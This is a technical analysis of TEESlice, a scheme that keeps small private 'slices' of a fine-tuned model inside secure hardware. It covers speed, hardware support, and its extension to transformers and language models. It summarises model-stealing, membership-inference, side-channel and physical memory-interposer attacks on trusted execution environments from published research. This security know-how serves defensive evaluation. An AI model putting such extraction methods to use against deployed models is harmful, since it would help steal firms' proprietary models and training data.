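New consumer computers can't run the SGX prototype. Intel confirmed on its support forum that its 11th-generation desktop processors lack SGX. In a later reply, Intel said it had discontinued the feature on Core processors but still offered it on Xeon server chips, including the Xeon 6 line launched in 2025.

Older consumer chips may also be unable to complete the remote attestation that the firm requires before it releases the slices' weights. Intel shut down its original attestation service for SGX, which used a method called EPID, on 2 April 2025. According to Intel's support pages, every consumer processor with SGX supports EPID. The firm would have to check whether a particular older chip also works with the replacement.

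On servers, the reasons for dividing a model have changed. According to Intel, the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors raised SGX's protected memory limit from 256 MB to 512 GB per processor. The delay has shrunk too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that SGX and TDX slowed the language model Llama 2 by only 4% to 10% on a recent server processor. On Li and colleagues' desktop, a ResNet18 ran about ten times slower with SGX than without it on the same processor.

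Newer hardware probably doesn't fully explain that difference. Li and colleagues blame the enclave's limited memory and processor cores. But a shortage of memory can't be the main cause, because a VGG16, which is far too big for the enclave, slowed down by a factor of only 7.2, less than the much smaller ResNet18. The number of cores and the quality of the software inside the enclave may matter more.

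With a better TEE, most of the remaining slowdown comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. In *SpliTEE* (2026), small language models ran 13 times slower on a processor than on a GPU, and 14 times slower inside TDX. If the TEE on TEESlice's original desktop ran only 7% slower than the ordinary processor, and transfers took as long as before, a rough calculation suggests that a whole ResNet18 in the TEE would handle about 74 images a second and its hybrid about 128. The hybrid's speed advantage would fall from 7.6 times to about 1.7 times, and the firm would have to weigh that against the lost accuracy and the supply of pads.

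Nobody appears to have published a timing of TEESlice on a phone. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested other systems in 2025 on two small boards with TrustZone. They enlarged the secure memory to 64 MB on the Hikey960, a development board with a phone processor, and to 32 MB on the Raspberry Pi 3B+. If TEESlice needed as much memory in TrustZone as in SGX, all 20 hybrids would just fit on the Hikey960, but only one would fit on the Raspberry Pi.

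GroupCover, one of the systems they timed, disguises its weights but otherwise divides the work and masks the features much as TEESlice does. On the Hikey960, GroupCover took 0.926 seconds to run a ResNet18 on a 32-by-32-pixel image, while running the whole network in the TEE took 0.299 seconds. At 128 by 128, GroupCover was faster, taking 1.083 seconds against 1.368. At 224 by 224, it ran out of secure memory.

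For the smallest images on this board, the network's own calculations took 0.497 seconds and masking took 0.403, while communication took only 0.023. Sun and colleagues found that small calculations ran faster on the phone's processor than on its GPU. TEESlice might do some of the masking in advance and has no disguised weights to restore, but it also has to run its slices. For small images on a phone like this, keeping the whole ResNet18 inside the TEE could well be faster than TEESlice.

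## Is the result as hard to steal as a model kept wholly inside secure hardware?

The case for private slices rests on three premises:

1. Every weight stored outside the TEE is already public.
2. The TEE masks everything it sends to the GPU with fresh random numbers, and checks what comes back.
3. Nobody can read what happens inside the TEE.

If all three hold, the phone's owner sees only the public backbone, random-looking numbers and the app's labels. The numbers reveal nothing about the slices, because anyone could run the public backbone's layers on random inputs and get numbers with exactly the same statistical pattern.

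This reasoning shows that a divided hybrid is as safe as the same hybrid kept wholly inside the TEE. In the published attacks, Zhang et al. and Li et al. instead compare the hybrid with the original fine-tuned model kept inside the TEE, which is a different network.

### What the device's owner can see

A firm can check the first premise by comparing the stored backbone with the public download. Rival schemes that put disguised private weights on the GPU allow no such check. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness shared by three of them, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Schemes of this kind reorder or rescale the columns of a weight matrix, or add masks with a simple structure, but much of each column's direction survives and still resembles the public model. That resemblance was enough to build accurate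 substitutes.

A completely random mask would hide the weights, but to cancel it, the TEE would have to multiply the mask by the user's input, which is as much work as running the layer itself. Private slices avoid this because the TEE masks the features instead, so it can prepare the cancellation in advance.

The second premise covers the values that cross the boundary but not their timing, which could reveal where the slices are. The GPU runs the same 20 convolutions wherever the slices are, so message sizes don't reveal their positions, but the pauses between messages might. In the published timings, the slices took about 7 milliseconds per image. If a hybrid kept six slices, each would add a little over a millisecond, while data transfer and non-linear layers take about half a millisecond per convolution. An observer with an ordinary clock could probably detect the difference.

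*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a more thorough method on whole networks inside SGX. The attacker controls the operating system, interrupts the enclave after almost every instruction and records how long each step takes. The attacker uses the pattern of delays to identify which functions are running, and infers the layers from them. The method recovered network architectures with 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% accuracy for three common software libraries. The attacker needs no physical access but must have a copy of the program and know which library it uses.

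A firm should therefore assume that an attacker can learn the layout of the slices. Private data influenced this layout through pruning, so the layout leaks a little information about that data. With 13 candidate slices there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible layouts, so the leak is at most 13 bits. That is no more than two answers from a 100-class model could reveal, at up to 6.6 bits each.

### How well did attacks on the hybrid work?

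Li and colleagues attacked TEESlice as they had attacked the earlier schemes, with an attacker who knows the hybrid's structure and starts from the public backbone weights. They also tried two other attackers. One knows the backbone but nothing about the slices. The other uses the original model's architecture, an assumption they consider unrealistic because the firm never ships that model.

The table averages the results over the five original models. It gives the substitute's accuracy in percent, and the last column expresses that accuracy as an average multiple of the accuracy reached when the whole model is shielded.

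| Target and attacker's knowledge | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole original in TEE | 16.4 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 46.4 | 1.00× |
| Hybrid, backbone and slice layout known | 26.4 | 10.2 | 31.3 | 49.6 | 1.32× |
| Hybrid, only backbone known | 24.1 | 17.2 | 32.7 | 51.8 | 1.46× |
| Hybrid, original's architecture used | 22.1 | 12.3 | 32.3 | 50.7 | 1.30× |
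| Unprotected original | 91.2 | 72.6 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 4.57× |

None of these attacks produced a useful copy of the hybrid. Outside the four-way UTKFace task, the best substitute in any variant was 42.02% accurate. The average for the main attack is 1.23 rather than 1.32 on the conference paper's smaller set of 12 cases.

Li and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's protection is comparable with whole-model shielding and beats the best earlier scheme in every case. However, the hybrid did not beat the best earlier scheme in the two ResNet34 cases where Magnitude nearly matched whole-model shielding. Whether its protection is comparable with whole-model shielding depends on how one reads very uneven results. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the attacker reached 30.87% against the hybrid and 14.62% against the fully shielded original, but for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attacker reached 10.90% against the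 hybrid and 15.41% against the original.

The attacker did better against the hybrid in 15 of the 20 cases. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 20 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although the cases share datasets and are not fully independent.

The masked traffic can't be the cause, because the attack never uses it. If the firm moved the entire hybrid into the TEE, this attacker would get the same labels and could download the same backbone, so the result would be the same. The test therefore measures the effect of replacing the original with a hybrid, not whether the masking works. An attacker who copied the backbone from the device would gain an extra advantage only if private information remained in its normalisation averages.

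The variants only weakly support the idea that the hybrid might also be easier to imitate because the attacker starts with most of its weights. Attackers who knew only the backbone did better on average than those who also knew the slice layout, and attackers who used the original's architecture did about as well.

Differences in how the researchers ran the tests could explain much of the gap. When the original model is a ResNet18, the two variants should be the same attack, because the backbone is also a ResNet18. But they reached 25.63% and 17.33% on CIFAR-10, and 18.33% and 7.78% on CIFAR-100. Those differences, about 8 and 11 points, are as large as many of the gaps between the hybrid and the shielded original.

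Small samples probably account for some of this. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, so the 1% limit allows about 50 queries, or five per class. But random variation doesn't explain the STL-10 results well. Attackers who knew only the backbone scored between 32.51% and 32.77% against all five hybrids, while an attacker starting from a public ResNet18 scored 21.66% against the fully shielded ResNet18. The hybrid and the original classify about 86% and 88% of STL-10 test images correctly, so they would give mostly the same labels. The steady 11-point gap therefore suggests that the tests used different training settings or query images. A cleaner comparison would use the same starting network and queries against both targets and repeat each attack several times.

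### What can an attacker do with more queries?

Li and colleagues tested this more directly on CIFAR-100, using 50 to 30,000 queries. They attacked both the hybrids and the fully shielded originals with the same substitute models, including the hybrid's structure, the backbone alone and the original architectures. The attacker's accuracy was similar for both targets, and a Wilcoxon test showed no significant difference (p = 0.81).

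This is better evidence than the main table because the attacker has the same tools against both models. But a high p-value doesn't prove that the two are equally secure. The published test covers CIFAR-100, where the hybrid already looked harder to steal, but not CIFAR-10 or STL-10, where it looked easier.

Even if the model were as well protected as one kept wholly inside secure hardware, an attacker could still steal it through its answers. An attacker with 30,000 labelled images has 60% as many examples as the CIFAR-100 training set. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the effort of stealing a model from labels alone with that of training a new network from scratch. They also note that the attacker needs images covering every class, which can be hard to find for a medical model.

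To copy the skin-cancer app, a competitor would need thousands of photographs of moles and melanomas but wouldn't have to pay dermatologists to label them, because the app would supply the labels, with some mistakes. Collecting the labels could be quick, since the ResNet18 hybrids on the test desktop would answer 30,000 queries in about ten minutes.

The supply of pads could slow such an attacker. At 7.5 MB per photograph, 30,000 queries would use about 225 GB of precomputed pad data. If those data come from the firm's server, the firm can see how many photographs each device is processing and refuse further requests. Zhang and colleagues don't propose limiting queries this way. The firm would lose this control if the TEE prepared its own pads, though the TEE could count the photographs itself.

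Some attackers use methods from cryptanalysis, the study of code-breaking, to calculate a model's weights instead of imitating its answers. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, report that such methods have copied networks from labels alone with high fidelity, meaning that the copy reproduces even the original's mistakes. Their own approach adds side-channel measurements to split the extraction into smaller problems. A hybrid could be easier to attack this way than a fully private network because the attacker already knows the backbone's weights, but nobody appears to have tested this.

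### What does the 50% membership result mean?

Membership inference against the hybrid was right 50.00% of the time in all 20 cases, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the masked traffic and shielded slices. The result also follows from the design of the attack, which looks for traces of the training data in the attacker's substitute model. That substitute starts from public weights and is trained on at most a few hundred labels, so it contains almost no information about which images were in the training set.

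The twenty scores of exactly 50.00% are also suspicious. Random guessing on 10,000 images would typically score about half a point above or below 50%. The attack more likely gave every image the same answer, which is right half the time in this evenly balanced test.

A much simpler attack infers membership from labels by guessing that an image was in the training set whenever the app classifies it correctly. Against the original ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which had almost memorised its training images, this rule would be right for 99.99% of members and 38.31% of non-members, or about 69% overall. The attack needs one query per image and no substitute model, so it works just as well when the whole model is inside the TEE.

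More elaborate label-only attacks make small changes to an image and check whether the label changes, since a network's labels are often more stable on images it was trained on. The 50% results don't show how well these attacks would work either.

For a firm, the leak depends mostly on how much the model has memorised its training data. If the skin-cancer model were right on 95% of its training photographs and 90% of new ones, the simple rule would be right only 52.5% of the time. Hybrids might memorise less than conventionally fine-tuned models because they have fewer trainable weights, but the TEESlice papers don't report the training accuracies needed to check this.

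Differential privacy addresses this leak directly by adding noise during training to limit each example's influence. Li and colleagues note that it can reduce accuracy and isn't designed to prevent model stealing.

### Can software read the slices through the TEE?

The TEESlice papers set side channels aside and suggest adding existing defences against them. Several later attacks show how much depends on the third premise.

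Some attacks on secure hardware need only control of the device's software. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, a 2025 study of SGX enclaves, researchers recovered the weights and biases of a network's first layer with an average error below 1%. They exploited activation functions, such as ReLU, whose memory use can depend on the numbers they process. TEESlice runs these functions inside the TEE, so a ReLU that takes one path for positive numbers and another for negative ones could reveal the sign of each feature. A firm can avoid this by writing the function to perform the same steps for every input.

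The attack by Yuan and colleagues exploits the deterministic memory encryption used by many newer TEEs. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted data, so an observer who can't read the value can still see whether it has changed since the last write. While a network runs, the observer can collect a long record of repeats and changes that depends partly on the network's weights.

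Because the record doesn't contain enough information to recover every weight, Yuan and colleagues trained a second neural network to turn such records into weights for a substitute model that does the same job. They trained it on the attacker's own models, which performed other tasks on the same kind of input. The attacker then needs a record of only one run of the protected model for a two-class task, or one run per class if there are more classes. The attacker doesn't have to query the protected model or obtain images of the classes it recognises.

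On two-class image tasks, the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate, while the protected models were 90% to 98% accurate. On chest X-rays, the substitutes reached 83% to 89%. With ten classes, a simple substitute for a ResNet reached 68% to 73%, and a vote among 21 substitutes made from the same observations reached 91% to 94%.

In one test especially relevant to private slices, they assumed that only the attention layers of a vision transformer, an image network based on attention, were inside the TEE. On two-class tasks, the weights they generated for those layers gave accuracies of 78% to 97%. The test shows that shielding only part of a network doesn't prevent this kind of leak, though the shielded layers in TEESlice differ in being small additions to a frozen backbone.

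The results have important limits. The largest task had ten classes, and the researchers simulated the observations for the ResNets and other moderate-sized networks because the measurement tool didn't work with the latest firmware. They collected the transformer data with a tool for AMD's SEV, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines on servers. Park and colleagues add that a microcode patch can block that tool's method. They also note that software can't read SGX's encrypted memory even with full control of the operating system, so an attacker would need physical access to read it.

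### How much does physical access help?

A cloud company can lock its servers in a guarded building, but the owner of a phone or laptop has physical access to it and can open it, attach equipment and spend months on the attack. If a chip breaks, the attacker can buy another. Every copy of the app contains the same slices, so one successful attack is enough to steal the model permanently.

Memory encryption is meant to stop an attacker from reading data on the wires between the processor and its memory. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, describes it as a critical defence against physical attacks, but also lists design flaws that let attackers replace encrypted data, replay old data or learn from repeated values. Yuan and colleagues explain that designers accepted deterministic encryption because the alternative keeps a counter for each piece of memory, which takes more space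 and time as the protected area grows. The larger protected memories that make newer TEEs more practical can therefore come with weaker encryption.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploited this weakness on servers. Each used a device placed between the processor and its memory, and the cheapest device cost about $50. Together they defeated protections in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, a newer version of AMD's SEV. Some extracted the secret keys machines use for remote attestation. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary program look like a genuine TEE, and the firm's server would then send it the key to the slices.

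These results don't transfer directly to phones, which are built differently. TrustZone controls which programs can reach secure memory but doesn't encrypt it, and whether a phone adds encryption depends on the manufacturer.

Other physical methods may be less practical than they sound. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a November 2026 paper on power analysis, argues that extracting a network's weights from measurements of a chip's power use is harder than people think. One version of this attack needs no equipment because it uses the processor's own power readings, but according to Park and colleagues, recent Intel microcode updates obscure those readings when SGX is on.

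A hybrid could fail more easily than a fully shielded model, though a failure of the TEE would expose both. In a fully shielded ResNet18, the attacker has to recover changes spread over the whole network, while a hybrid's early slices have only a few thousand weights each. The attacker already knows the first slice's input, so a side channel that revealed its outputs would let them work out its weights. They could then calculate the input to the next slice and do the same there.

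## Does the method work for transformers and large language models?

The tests described so far used convolutional image networks. Large language models and many newer image models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a text model, and a small square patch of the picture in an image model. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part that passes information between tokens and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately.

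Most of a transformer block's weights are in six matrices, four in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part. These are ordinary linear layers, so the GPU can run them on masked features just as it runs the convolutions of a ResNet18. But attention also multiplies features by other features, and masking doesn't work for that step. Li and colleagues therefore proposed new slices and a new form of attention in the journal version of TEESlice.

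### LoRA layers as slices

The new slices use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it:

*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

For a layer with *d* inputs and *d* outputs, *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers and *B* expands them back to *d*. Li and colleagues set *r*, the rank, to 4, so each slice's correction depends on only four weighted sums of its input.

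The smaller models have a width *d* of 768. A slice therefore has 4 × 768 + 768 × 4 = 6,144 weights, while the full matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824, or 96 times as many. The ratio is 128 for the larger models, which have a width of 1,024. The slices for a ResNet18 were only 18 to 27 times smaller than the blocks beside them.

Developers often add *BA* to *W* after training, so that the finished model has no extra layers to run. A firm using private slices can't do this, because the merged matrix would be on the GPU, and an attacker could subtract the public *W* to get *BA*. Instead, the TEE has to compute *B*(*Ax*) separately, remove the mask from the GPU's result, and add the two.

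Li and colleagues attach slices to two of the attention matrices in every block, which gives 24 slices for a 12-block model and 48 for a 24-block model. They prune the slices under the same 1% accuracy rule as before, but rank them by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and remove those with the smallest sums. This replaces the importance scalar α, which they say is hard to train in large language models because the training is much more complex.

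This total is a rough guide because *A* and *B* affect the model only through their product. For example, weights of 4 and 1 have the same product as 2 and 2 but a larger sum. LoRA training usually starts with random values in *A* and zeros in *B*, so even a slice that has learned nothing has a sizeable total. Measuring the size of *BA* would avoid both problems. A poor ranking could make the hybrid slower or less accurate, but it would not expose any private weights.

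### Why masking fails for attention

Attention uses three of its matrices to turn each token's features into a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to each other token. A softmax turns the scores into proportions, which attention uses as weights to average the values.

Suppose a query *q* is 3 and a key *k* is 5, and the TEE hides them with the pads *a* = 10 and *b* = 20. The GPU multiplies 13 by 25 and returns 325. In general,

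(*q* + *a*)(*k* + *b*) = *qk* + *qb* + *ak* + *ab*

To recover *qk* = 15, the TEE has to subtract *qb* = 60, *ak* = 50 and *ab* = 200. It can calculate *ab* in advance because both numbers are pads, but *qb* and *ak* depend on the user's input, so it can only calculate them during the prediction. Each of these two terms is a matrix product of the same size as the original, so together they take about twice as much work as the original multiplication, although Li and colleagues write that they take the same amount. The TEE would do better to multiply the queries and keys itself.

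Sending the queries to the GPU without a mask would expose the slices. In the first block, the attacker can calculate *x* from the chosen photograph and already knows the public *W*. The attacker can therefore subtract *Wx* from the query to get *BAx*, and with enough examples can solve for *BA*. If the model divides each photograph into 197 tokens, about four photographs would be enough.

Keeping attention inside the TEE is safe but slow. Zhou and colleagues note that the computation for these token-to-token products grows with the square of the sequence length, so long texts are the slowest. Memory is also a problem, because a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens as it writes to avoid recomputing them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, these take about 131 KB per token at 16 bits per number. A 1,000-token conversation would need about 131 MB, more than the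 roughly 93 MB of usable SGX memory on the machine Li and colleagues used.

### The proposed substitute

Li and colleagues propose replacing some of the ordinary attention with a linear version that multiplies features only by stored weights, so that the GPU can work on masked data. They expect that replacing all of it would greatly reduce accuracy. During training, each block therefore mixes the two:

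output = β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

Training adjusts β for each block and adds the sum of the βs to the loss, which favours linear attention wherever it doesn't reduce accuracy much. Afterwards, the firm switches blocks with a small β to linear attention. Blocks with a large β keep ordinary attention, which the TEE presumably still has to run.

The paper reports neither accuracy nor speed for this substitute. Linear attention also needs weights that are not in the public backbone. If the firm trains them on private data and puts them on the GPU, it exposes private weights that partition before training is supposed to protect. The firm could instead train them on public data and freeze them, but Li and colleagues don't specify this.

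The formula is also unclear about how the attention proportions combine with the values, since weighting the values by the proportions would again multiply features by features. The best-known kind of linear attention also multiplies features by features. It reorders the multiplications to save time on long texts, but this doesn't make them easier to mask.

Other researchers have tried to extend masking to transformers. *SpliTEE* describes TwinShield, a system that aims to protect the weights, the user's input and the correctness of the results on untrusted cloud servers. According to that paper, TwinShield, like Slalom, loses accuracy because it has to round numbers.

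### Results on image transformers

In the journal version's section on large language models, Li and colleagues tested only vision transformers, which classify images. They used two sizes, Base and Large, each with patches of 16 or 32 pixels. The table gives the 2024 accuracies in percent, first for the original model and then for the hybrid. The last column gives the slices' share of the computation.

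| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Slices' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 97.85 → 97.69 | 89.40 → 89.03 | 99.35 → 99.35 | 0.077–0.096% |
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 98.39 → 98.30 | 90.72 → 90.31 | 99.15 → 99.26 | 0.105–0.112% |
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 98.92 → 98.64 | 92.83 → 92.16 | 99.70 → 99.67 | 0.072–0.102% |
| Large, 32-pixel patches | 98.85 → 98.73 | 92.28 → 91.50 | 99.58 → 99.57 | 0.077–0.090% |

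The published table and text conflict on which model was more accurate. The table's caption puts the original first in each cell, which would mean that the hybrid gained accuracy in ten of the 12 cases, but the text describes slight losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The caption is probably wrong, because the cost figures under it clearly put the hybrid first, at 0.084% against 100% in one cell. Reading the accuracies in that order also gives an average loss of 0.23 points, which agrees with the 0.235% in the text. The table above uses this order.

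On that reading, all 12 hybrids meet the 1% rule, and the largest loss is 0.78 points. The ResNet18 did worse, losing 3.15 points on CIFAR-100. The comparison is also cleaner than most earlier ones because each hybrid uses the same kind of network as its original. But the datasets are easy for these models, which had already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs. Even so, the hybrid of the Large model with 16-pixel patches made 136 mistakes per 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 108 for the original.

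The slices account for 0.089% of the computation on average, compared with 3.44% for the convolutional networks. LoRA layers are so small that pruning hardly changes this share. Keeping every slice would have raised it to only about 0.13% to 0.17%, so the published figures suggest that pruning kept roughly half to four-fifths of the slices.

That average leaves out the attention products, which multiply features by features. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, these products account for about 1% to 4% of the models' arithmetic, or 10 to 50 times as much as the slices. Unless the substitute attention works, the TEE has to compute these products as well as the non-linear layers. Li and colleagues did not time the transformers, so the effect on speed is unknown.

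They did not attack the vision transformers either. The argument that masked traffic and public weights reveal nothing about the slices applies to LoRA too, but only if the TEE also protects the attention products.

### The test on a language model

The attack results for text come from BART, a language model that Li and colleagues tested on three classification tasks. The tasks are to determine whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's substitute in percent.

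| Task | No protection | TEESlice | Whole model in TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 50.92 | 50.92 |
| MRPC | 85.05 | 68.64 | 68.87 |
| RTE | 66.79 | 46.93 | 48.38 |
| Average | 81.46 | 55.49 | 56.05 |

The attack was too weak to show whether TEESlice is really as safe as whole-model shielding, as the results suggest. The substitute models learned almost nothing from either target. Their score of 50.92% on SST-2 is what a model gets by always answering "positive", since 444 of the 872 sentences in the standard development set are positive. Their 68.38% on MRPC is what a model gets by always answering "yes". RTE also has two possible answers, and their scores on it are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

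That is surprisingly poor for SST-2. Under the usual 1% limit, the attacker would have had more than 600 labelled sentences, and fine-tuning a public language model on that many normally gives a fairly good sentiment classifier. The training of the substitutes may have failed, so this attack is poor evidence that the two targets are equally hard to steal, though they might also be equally hard to steal with a stronger attack.

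Li and colleagues don't say whether BART's slices were LoRA layers, so it is unclear whether any attack was tested on the LoRA version. They give the saving in shielded computation only as more than tenfold.

### Later tests on models that write text

In *CoreGuard*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) report a result that looks very damaging for TEESlice on generative models. They tested four language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (Spider), medical questions (PubMedQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD). One of the methods they compared, NPLO, shields the task-specific adapters and leaves the backbone on the GPU. It is named after the first TEESlice paper, *No Privacy Left Outside*.

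The attacker copies the exposed weights and fine-tunes them on the full training set for one of the tasks, whereas the attacker in the TEESlice tests had only 1% of the training data. The table shows the attacker's accuracy in percent with the largest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Protection | GSM8K | Spider | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.07 | 40.04 | 77.00 | 75.91 |
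| Adapters only (NPLO) | 53.83 | 41.73 | 77.00 | 75.20 |
| CoreGuard | 6.22 | 1.08 | 11.00 | 10.01 |
| Whole model | 4.05 | 0.22 | 10.50 | 9.71 |

Across all four models, the attacker's accuracy was 9.59 times the whole-model figure with NPLO and 9.58 times with no protection. Li, Luo and colleagues conclude that shielding only the adapters offers no defence.

This follows from the threat model, in which the backbone is the firm's secret and an attack succeeds if the attacker can adapt it to a new task. In the main tests, the deployed models were base models without any task-specific training, so there was no private slice to steal. NPLO exposed the same weights as no protection did, and the small differences between their results are probably training noise.

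The attacker facing whole-model shielding knew only the architecture and had to train without pretrained weights. If a real firm used Llama 3, that attacker could download the weights and do as well as in the unprotected case. The results show a risk for firms whose backbone is itself valuable, but they don't measure how well TEESlice protects a slice on a public backbone.

The closest test of private LoRA slices on text models is PKUS, a server system that Cai, An and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*. Companies with specialist knowledge supply adapters to a language model that someone else operates. Each company trains its adapter on its own computers and prunes it. The adapter then runs in a TEE on the operator's server, while the backbone runs on an untrusted GPU. Several of the researchers, including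 Cai, also worked on TEESlice.

With GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, PKUS matched full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA on SST-2, SQuAD and MNLI (a larger task of the same kind as RTE). The accuracy results suggest that pruned LoRA slices can adapt a text model well. PKUS also ran 8.1 to 11.9 times faster than running entirely in a processor TEE or using a basic split between processor and GPU. These speedups apply to a server and may not carry over to a phone.

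*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) put the LoRA layers of a modified Llama 2 inside SGX and used masking inspired by TEESlice. The model produced 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 entirely inside the TEE. But this design also shields the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's weights, and the test model had only four layers. The test computer had a Core i9-14900KF, which Intel released well after removing SGX from its desktop processors, so the timings may come from a software simulation of SGX.

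### What slows a generative model down

Running a whole language model inside a TEE can be even slower than running an image network there. *LoRO*, which describes one of the weight-disguising schemes that Zhou and colleagues later broke, reports a delay 112 times that of an unprotected model and attributes it to moving data in and out of limited secure memory. A language model could therefore gain a lot from private slices, but masking its features also adds substantial overhead.

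The CoreGuard paper estimates the traffic for ShadowNet, which sends data between the TEE and the GPU for every linear layer, much as TEESlice does. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 224 such layers and would need 448 transfers per generated token. With a 128-token prompt, these transfers would move about 1.3 GB, which takes 1.3 seconds on a typical phone. Later tokens should need far less data if the model stores its keys and values, but just as many transfers.

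The storage needed for pads is harder to reduce. At 3 bytes per number, as in Slalom, the precomputed outputs for this model's linear layers take about 4 MB for every token it reads or writes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would use about 4 GB, compared with 7.5 MB for a photograph in a ResNet18 hybrid. A firm would be strongly tempted to store only a few pads and mix them, the shortcut that Saini and colleagues broke.

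Wang and colleagues try to reduce the traffic by shielding fewer adapters. Their system, AegisGuard, adds random noise to the adapters during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find which ones matter most for model stealing. It keeps those in the TEE, compresses them and leaves the rest on the GPU. In their 2025 tests, AegisGuard ran inference two to three times faster than leading earlier methods and cut secure memory use by a factor of four. The attacker's substitute was about 39% accurate, the same as with full shielding.

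Ziqi Zhang, lead author of the first TEESlice paper, also worked on AegisGuard, but AegisGuard does not keep TEESlice's main guarantee. It places some weights trained on private data on the GPU, so the firm again has to test whether those weights help an attacker.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on TEESlice's own LoRA design in a model that writes text. Such a model's answers would also reveal more than the single labels that Zhang and colleagues assumed. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 100-token answer could carry up to 1,700 bits of information, compared with at most 6.6 for a label from a 100-class model. Real text is much more predictable, so it carries less information than this maximum, but it still gives an attacker far more to train a substitute model on than labels do.

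## When is it a better choice than the other ways to protect a model on a device?

Private slices protect only what private training adds to a public model. They replace *D*, the change that fine-tuning would make to the public weights *P*, and leave *P* where the device's owner can copy it. The firm loses nothing if *P* is already on the internet, but this method would expose a *P* that the firm had kept secret.

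### A hospital and a laboratory

Suppose a hospital adapts a public ResNet18 to its own scans and sends the classifier to clinics that it doesn't run. A hybrid would protect everything the hospital wants to keep private, including any traces of its patients, because all of it comes from the private training. But the hospital would do better to shield the whole model, which loses no accuracy and is fast enough for this use. On the desktop that Li and colleagues used, a complete ResNet18 took about 130 milliseconds per image inside SGX and a hybrid took about 17, a difference that a clinic checking 200 chest X-rays a day wouldn't notice.

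The case for the hybrid is stronger for a CT scan with 300 cross-sections. If the clinic classified each one separately at the same speeds, the whole model would take about 39 seconds and the hybrid about 5. The hybrid would use roughly 2.25 GB of precomputed pad data, or the TEE could prepare the pads itself in a little under 40 seconds of idle time before the scan. Private slices therefore suit work that comes in bursts. The hospital also needs access to its scans to train the slices, because it can't turn a finished classifier into a hybrid without that training.

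Shielding only a small private slice is a poor choice for a laboratory that has trained its own language model from scratch, because its main asset is the base network, which may have cost millions of dollars. If the laboratory freezes that network as the backbone and shields only a few LoRA slices, anyone with the device can copy the base network from ordinary memory and fine-tune it for other tasks. In the CoreGuard tests, adapter-only shielding did no better than no protection.

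The laboratory could publish the base network and keep only its later fine-tuning private. Private slices would then work as intended, but competitors would get the base network for free, and the laboratory could not undo the release. This makes sense only if the laboratory already planned to release those weights. Otherwise, it needs a method that protects the whole network.

Some developers fall between these two cases. A company might take a public language model and train it further on a huge collection of legal documents, which makes *D* large and changes every matrix. A LoRA slice of rank 4 can express only a narrow range of changes to a matrix, so the company may need much wider slices to keep what the model has learned. Wider slices would take more time and memory in the TEE.

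### Other designs with a separate private part

Several other systems train a small private part to work alongside a larger exposed network, but their exposed networks are not simply public downloads.

*MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts a full-sized network outside the TEE and a very thin copy inside. The thin copy has the same types of layer from the second layer onwards, but its convolutions have only one to four channels. After each layer, the exposed network sends a few channels of its features into the TEE, where the thin copy combines them with its own. Finally, the TEE adds the two networks' scores and returns a label. The designers train both networks together from random weights, even where public weights exist, to make the exposed network depend more on the thin copy.

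A year later, most of the same researchers started instead from the finished private model. In *TBNet*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use that model as the exposed branch and add a shielded branch with the same architecture. Joint training moves some of the model's knowledge into the shielded branch. They then prune both branches together, removing 10% of the channels in each round. Finally, they restore the exposed branch to its state before the last round, so that its layout no longer matches the shielded one.

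GNNVault applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify items by using both their features and their links to other items. In an online shop, the items might be products with public prices and categories, while the links come from customers' private buying habits. One layer computes

*H*′ = σ(*ÂHW*)

Here *H* holds the items' current features, *W* the weights and *Â* the links, and σ is a non-linear function. Because every prediction uses *Â*, the device has to store the links as well as the model. *Graph in the Vault* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the exposed network on a substitute graph that joins each item to the two items with the most similar features. It then freezes that network and trains a smaller one, the rectifier, to correct the frozen network's features using the real links. The rectifier and the real links stay in the TEE.

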